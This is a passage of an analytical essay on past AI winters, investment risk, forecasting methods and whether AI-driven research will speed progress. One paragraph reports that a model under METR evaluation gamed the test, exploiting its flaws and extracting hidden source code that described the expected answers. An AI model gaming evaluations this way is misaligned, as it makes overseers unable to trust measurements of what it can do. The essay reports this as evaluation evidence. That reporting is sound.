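The field also repeatedly depended on a few large funders, including the agencies that asked for the ALPAC report and, in the 1980s, DARPA. A committee or a new law could therefore do a lot of damage in one place while the field kept growing elsewhere.

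People have repeatedly seen a demonstration and wrongly assumed that most of the work on a product was done. Mitchell writes that Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and that his brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. IBM described its quiz-playing program Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and others called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. The claim about GPT-3 has held up better, since the model was a first step towards today's chatbots and coding agents, which use much the same network design.

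Mitchell also explains why demonstrations mislead. People find chess hard and seeing easy, but for machines it has usually been the reverse, so an impressive demonstration is little evidence that a machine can do the ordinary tasks around it. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. A driver takes less than a second to notice that a lane is closed for roadworks, but ten years later Waymo's cars still missed some of these closures.

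Finally, methods stay in use after their names fall out of favor. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to put "artificial intelligence" on her job applications. Companies kept using the ideas behind expert systems under the label "business logic". Software agents, by contrast, have now had two booms under the same name. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 paper warning that companies which ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later its author and a colleague said that expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that agents would take over the "business logic" of corporate software.

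### What is different now

Governments paid for most of the research before 1980 and remained large sponsors in the boom that followed, but today companies and their investors pay for most of it. Customers also spend far more than they did then. The whole AI industry had sales of at most a few billion dollars in 1988, while OpenAI and Anthropic alone now appear to take in about $135 billion a year.

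The method is also more general. DEC could not use XCON's rules to read a contract, but one language model can translate, write programs and answer customers, so a disappointment in one market need not spread to the others. But every product built on these models shares their weaknesses, and a fault that proved impossible to fix would affect all of them at once.

Kautz doubts that a third winter will follow the third summer, and these differences are the best reasons to agree with him. No single committee can cut off the money, because part of it comes from millions of customers. Those customers are paying for products that already work, while the sponsors of 1966 and 1973 were paying for promised results. Several people have also announced a downturn too early. Cross, in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, reported before ChatGPT existed that many people felt AI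 had failed to deliver. Hiltzik (2024), in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, treated a one-day paper loss of almost $10 billion by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia as a sign that companies were finding AI's usefulness elusive.

But private funding can fall faster than public funding. A research agency takes years to wind down its grants, while investors can sell their shares in an afternoon, and they have paid for growth that has not happened yet.

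A rough calculation shows how much growth they need. Companies invested about $252 billion in AI in 2024, according to the figure Senator cites. For investors to get that back over five years with a 10 percent return, it has to bring in about $66 billion a year after running costs. If they invest the same amount every year, they will be recovering five years' worth of investment at once, so the industry has to earn about $330 billion a year after running costs. The $135 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in is before costs. The comparison is too harsh in some ways, because the $252 billion covers far more than these two companies and many others earn money from AI. OpenAI's revenue has also more than tripled in a year. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled, it would reach about $400 billion and the investment would look much safer, but if growth stalled, investors would lose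 much of their money.

Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Investors are still willing to fund AI, and Anthropic has been preparing a share offering that could be the largest ever. But McKinsey found no increase in the share of firms that see any effect on their profits from AI. Gartner reported in 2026 that only 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents, while more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. American firms have been adopting AI in general at half a percentage point a month. If agents spread at that rate, only about 29 percent of organisations would have them within two years. The American and Gartner figures cover different organisations, and agents may well spread faster, but adoption could still fall well short of these plans.

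A crash in share prices would not in itself be an AI winter. British railway shares collapsed in the nineteenth century, and the companies went on to build the network with the money they had raised. The dotcom crash of 2000 put 135 sizeable internet companies out of business, according to The Economist, but telecoms firms had already laid the fibre-optic cables that today's internet uses. A long pause in AI investment would leave less behind for a recovery, because the chips in a data centre are out of date within several years, whereas railway lines and cables last for decades. The trained models would remain, and so would the customers who already find them useful.

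## Using past cycles to forecast

Forecasters can roughly estimate the chance of another AI winter by counting past ones, and can estimate a range of dates for a new method to reach wide use from how long earlier methods took. Both calculations are short, but the results depend heavily on choices the forecaster makes beforehand.

### The chance of another winter

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If the event has happened in s of the last n years, the estimated chance for next year is:

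(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. They prevent a forecaster from concluding that something is impossible just because it has not happened yet.

AI has had a name for about 70 years, and the standard account has two winters, which began in 1974 and in the late 1980s. The calculation for the next five years has four steps:

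1. The chance that a winter begins in any one year is (2 + 1) / (70 + 2), or 4.2 percent.
2. The chance that a year passes without one is 95.8 percent.
3. The chance of five such years in a row is 0.958^5, or 81 percent.
4. The chance of at least one new winter is therefore 19 percent.

If the disputed winter of the 1970s doesn't count, s is 1 and the estimate is 13 percent. The estimate should fall a little after each year without a winter, but that changes either result by less than half a percentage point.

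| Winters counted | Chance per year | Chance in five years | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (late 1980s) | 2.8% | 13% | 2% to 29% |
| 2 (also 1974) | 4.2% | 19% | 6% to 36% |
| 3 (also the neural network slump of the 1990s) | 5.6% | 25% | 9% to 43% |

The last column shows how little we can learn from one or two events. Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally plausible, then gives more weight to those that fit the record better. The formula gives the average of the resulting distribution, and the range covers its middle 90 percent. The three ranges overlap so much that the dispute about the 1970s matters less than the small number of winters.

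The rule also treats all 70 years alike, although a winter can't begin when the field is already in one, and AI had almost no commercial market to lose before 1980. Counting only from 1980 gives one winter in 46 years. The rule then gives a chance of 2/48 a year, which again results in 19 percent.

The rule can also be applied to booms instead of years. If the expert systems boom is the only finished one and it ended in a winter, the rule gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67 percent, for the chance that the present boom ends the same way. With two finished booms and two winters, it gives 75 percent. These figures set no deadline for the winter, so they don't contradict the 13 or 19 percent, but someone could choose the higher figures to alarm an audience or the lower ones to reassure it.

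Past winters provide even less evidence about what might cause the next one. The expert systems boom ended in disappointment, which doesn't help us estimate the chance that a chip shortage, a new law or a serious accident will end the current boom.

### Warnings from the markets

A base rate is only a starting point, and by late 2026 there was plenty of evidence for adjusting it. On 6 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq had entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent high. The immediate cause was that voters in the American midterm elections had backed limits on data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026), the Nasdaq was down about 18 percent later in the year, and the average company that does little besides AI had lost 53 percent of its market value.

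Professional investors had become doubtful too. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers. A record net 38 percent thought companies were investing too much, and 52 percent expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months.

Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School used a language model to score 170 years of articles in The Economist for signs of speculation. Their method gave a 97 percent probability that AI was in a financial bubble in September 2026, compared with 94 percent for the period before the dotcom crash. They also found that the press publishes many warnings that turn out to be overblown.

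False alarms limit how far a warning should move a forecast. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that warnings this strong come before 90 percent of winters but also appear in 30 percent of five-year periods without one. At a base rate of 13 percent, 130 out of 1,000 five-year periods would have a winter, 117 of them with a warning. Of the other 870, 261 would also have a warning. A forecaster who sees the warning should then put the chance of a winter at 117 out of 378, or 31 percent, so a winter would still be less likely than not.

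A bubble can also burst without causing a winter. Gary Gensler, who chaired America's Securities and Exchange Commission until 2025, makes a purely economic forecast in Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*. He expects a "repricing and a softening of the economy" before November 2028, and cites railways, electricity in the 1920s and the dotcom boom as precedents. His forecast has a deadline, so it can be scored. But railways, electricity and the internet all kept spreading after their crashes, so AI use may keep growing even if he is right.

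Timing is the hardest part of a cycle to forecast. The fund manager Joshua Brown published an article called "The AI Bubble of 2023" in February of that year, when Nvidia's shares cost $22. NDTV Profit notes that they later reached $244. Even if they fell by half from that peak, they would still be worth more than five times their price when he wrote.

### Dating the wide use of software agents

The second calculation needs a specific capability, such as agents that can complete a day's software work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, with its 12-hour result on METR's tests. Wide use would mean a quarter of professional programmers routinely hand over a day's work at a time.

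It is debatable whether 2026 marks the first sustained use or only a convincing demonstration. OpenAI's researchers already run agents all day, but the agents completed only 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The table adds the lags of the earlier AI methods to 2026 under both assumptions.

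| What happened in 2026 | Past methods used | Earliest | Median | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sustained use | The six that reached wide use | 2027 | 2031–32 | 2045 |
| First sustained use | All eight that reached sustained use | 2027 | 2034–35 | Perhaps never |
| Demonstration only | The six that reached wide use | 2028 | 2035 | 2052 |
| Demonstration only | All nine | 2028 | 2051 | Perhaps never |

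The medians alone differ by up to twenty years. Adding the economic examples widens the range. Electric motors took 26 years to go from first use to wide use and computers at work took 33, which would give forecasts of 2052 and 2059.

A forecaster can narrow this range only by deciding which past cases agents resemble. If a better agent is an upgrade to a coding tool that programmers already have, it most resembles neural translation and language models in search, which took one or two years and point to 2027 or 2028. If a team has to reorganise who writes code, who checks it and who answers for mistakes, expert systems are a closer match, and their eight-year lag points to 2034. Programmers adopted earlier coding assistants quickly, which favours the shorter lag, but an agent's day of work produces far more code to check than a single suggestion from an earlier assistant, which favours the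 longer one.

Two complements worth watching are reliability and cost. Reliability varies a lot by task. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring the training of models but only 25 percent of jobs writing code to run the models for users. As for cost, the median OpenAI researcher in October used 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays each day, worth about $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $420 per agent workday. That is affordable for a company that pays programmers American salaries but not for most others.

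### Scoring the forecasters

Several people have used AI's past cycles to predict its future, or have predicted a turn in the current one.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Patrick Winston | "romantic expectations" may lead to "great disappointment" | Right |
| 1984 | Drew McDermott | An AI winter, or "even a milder version", is not very likely | Wrong |
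| 1984 | Roger Schank | Doomsday is coming for AI | Broadly right |
| October 2018 | Kai-Fu Lee | No "renaissance age with a zillion discoveries" | Mostly wrong |
| February 2020 | Henry Kautz | A third winter may not follow the third summer | Right so far |
| Mid-2021 | Melanie Mitchell | The cycle of springs and winters is "likely to continue" | Not so far |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | Wrong about the pace of progress |
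| Early 2023 | William Eden | Another AI winter is on its way | Not so far |

McDermott's forecast has a much better reputation than it deserves. Mitchell quotes his worst case as a warning that came true about five years later, but leaves out the sentence where McDermott called it unlikely. The details were also only partly right, since some of the best-known start-ups lasted into the late 1990s.

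Others on the 1984 panel came closer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA listed four possible futures, and one of them, disillusionment and a retreat to the conditions of four or five years earlier, describes what happened fairly well. But he did not choose between them, and he expected government funding to continue. Schank told the panel that a former student had asked him whether doomsday was coming, and he had said yes. He had a failed forecast of his own to learn from. McDermott and colleagues record that ten years earlier he had told a sceptical colleague he could solve certain problems in ten years, and he had not solved them.

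Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, based his worry on the past. He told Fortune in 1982, in a remark Muehlhauser quotes, that researchers had exaggerated when money was short and that a fad could end in disappointment "as happened before". Schank gave a specific reason that an observer could have checked, the inexperienced AI groups at large companies, but neither man gave a date.

Lee's forecast is harder to score. Nearly everything in AI since 2018 builds on deep learning, as he said it would. But human feedback, reasoning models and large gains from scaling are more than "mere applications", and on 9 October 2018 he told Quartz's audience to expect the opposite of what happened over the next eight years.

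The optimistic forecasts of 2020 have held up so far. In AIhub (2020), a discussion among researchers published that March, the computer scientist Michael Littman said he had become a little less worried about an AI winter. He argued that AI's large-scale use protected it against the worst outcomes. Kautz had expressed similar doubts about a third winter a month earlier. Neither said how long the good years would last, so a winter in 2030 could still count against both forecasts.

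Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared eight months before ChatGPT. He was right that language models would keep making strange mistakes, but progress sped up rather than stopping. The journalists who announced a downturn too early in 2020 and 2024 made the same kind of error when they noticed a real weakness and assumed it would stop improvement or investment.

Eden gave his reasons on Twitter, which makes his forecast easier to check. He argued that AI was too unreliable for most valuable work, that the world could supply at most about a hundred times more computing power, and that chatbots cost too much to run to compete with web search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown since then, which suggests that customers found enough uses where they could tolerate mistakes.

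The most precise forecast, in a March 2023 reply to Eden, was a 5 percent chance of a winter by 2030. The reply defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. Laplace's rule, applied to the two past winters accepted in the reply, would have given about 27 percent over those seven years. Most of the difference came from evidence of demand, such as how quickly people had adopted ChatGPT.

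The reply's forecast is still open and looks less safe than it did a year ago. Tom's Guide mentions estimates that spending on AI infrastructure has reached $800 billion a year. Under the reply's definition, a fall by half would count as a winter, even though the remaining $400 billion would exceed the $252 billion that companies invested in 2024. The two totals cover different kinds of spending, but the comparison shows why a forecast of a winter should also specify a level of spending or a fall in use.

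### Whether past hype should discount present forecasts

Muehlhauser's 2016 study of old AI forecasts gives little support for heavily discounting today's predictions. He was testing the common argument that we should discount them because people have always overhyped AI.

The argument needs several independent episodes of exaggeration about human-level AI, but Muehlhauser found only one, in the field's early years. He didn't count the boom of the 1980s because it was about specialised programs. Experts had also learned from the first episode, and after about 1973 few of them discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The main collection of published forecasts is also not very diverse. Of its 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser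 warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample.

More recent evidence points to the opposite error, underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. In a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI concluded that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

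These misses were about test scores, whereas forecasts of products have mostly been too optimistic, like the eighteen failed self-driving forecasts on Brooks's list. Discounting every forecast equally for hype would therefore have made recent forecasts of capabilities less accurate and recent forecasts of deployment more accurate. Executives announcing a product also have reasons to name an early date, while the members of FRI's panels have nothing to sell.

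Longer-range surveys are harder to judge. Mitchell reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2018 gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2060. In spring 2026, FRI's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century, and the superforecasters said 2047. FRI set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The surveys' definitions differ too much for the similar dates to show that opinion has not changed. But if the panel underestimates progress over the next year or two, its median date of 2050 deserves less trust as well.

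### Extending the trend instead

Forecasters who extrapolate trends ignore cycles and extend a line fitted to recent measurements. In November 2025, when the press was announcing the end of scaling, someone could have drawn a line through Epoch AI's capability scores for o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Extending it by nine and a half months would have given 165.6 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, less than two points away. Anyone who expected a turning point would have missed by more.

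Forecasters' judgment has sometimes done worse than simple trend extrapolation, but extrapolating from the wrong years can also produce forecasts that are too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, discusses a prediction she made on 14 January 2026 about the length of software task that the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20. She predicted 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks a model had reached about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

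The forecaster had to choose which of two trends from the same chart to extend. Starting from five hours, doubling every six months gives 20 hours after a year, while doubling every three and a half months, the pace since the end of 2024, gives 54.

The measurements are also becoming less reliable. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had to guess how long some of the longest tasks would take a person. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model exploited flaws in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*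 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A deeper objection is that success on a test may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He finds that the tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time at OpenAI are far shorter than the charts imply, and that their length grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

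OpenAI's own figures seem to conflict with this, because iXBT reports large gains between March and the autumn.

| Length of task for a person | Completed in March | Completed by autumn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation reconciles them. METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. If we fit such a curve to each column and treat the typical tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, agents succeed half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours by autumn. That length doubles roughly every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart, though from a much lower level. But the length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80 percent figures are much less certain because they lie well outside the data, but they fit Naam's finding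 that agents can now attempt much longer tasks without being much more dependable.

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The table understates the improvement if staff handed over harder work, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

A trend line can fail to predict how fast a product will spread, even when everyone agrees on the measurement. If Waymo's weekly rides had kept growing at their rate up to April 2025, they would have reached 1.25 million by March 2026, two and a half times the actual number. A theory of cycles tries to predict when a trend will end, which a trend line cannot do.

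### If AI does the research

All of these methods assume that AI research will continue roughly as it has, with people having the ideas and running the experiments. If AI systems take over that work, better models could produce still better models, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The length of past booms and the lags of past methods would then not be much of a guide.

The strongest evidence for it is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic withheld the detailed bottleneck analysis from publication. The result surprised METR's team. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation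 would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that unseen bottlenecks could appear.

OpenAI's staff also find agents very useful. The company asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 percent of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). The answer about computing power implies a factor of 1.4 (1 / 0.7). However, these are enthusiasts' guesses about a hypothetical trade, and research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

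The same survey contains the best evidence on the other side. Staff said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had still come mostly from people. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Researchers also thought they were still better than AI at choosing research directions, though one doubted this would last.

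The acceleration is hard to find in OpenAI's results. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch finds for the industry since late 2024. If OpenAI's progress had sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic's did, we would expect closer to 27 points a year. OpenAI may have sped up less than Anthropic, or the index may be too crude to tell. A moderate speed-up at both companies fits the evidence better than no effect or a runaway process.

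Even a large speed-up would not make AI research independent of investors, and it could make it more dependent on them. During the slump after expert systems, professors could work on unfashionable ideas with ordinary computers, but agents need a constant supply of expensive computing. At $2,400 a day, computing for the median OpenAI researcher's agents comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, on top of salary. OpenAI pays less for this computing than its customers would, but if investors forced it to halve its computing budget, it would immediately lose much of its automated research capacity.

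Faster research would also leave some adoption delays unchanged, since an agent that designs a better model in a week cannot shorten a hospital's trial of it. As estimates, the lags from past technologies would then be too long for the technical work but still roughly right for those delays.
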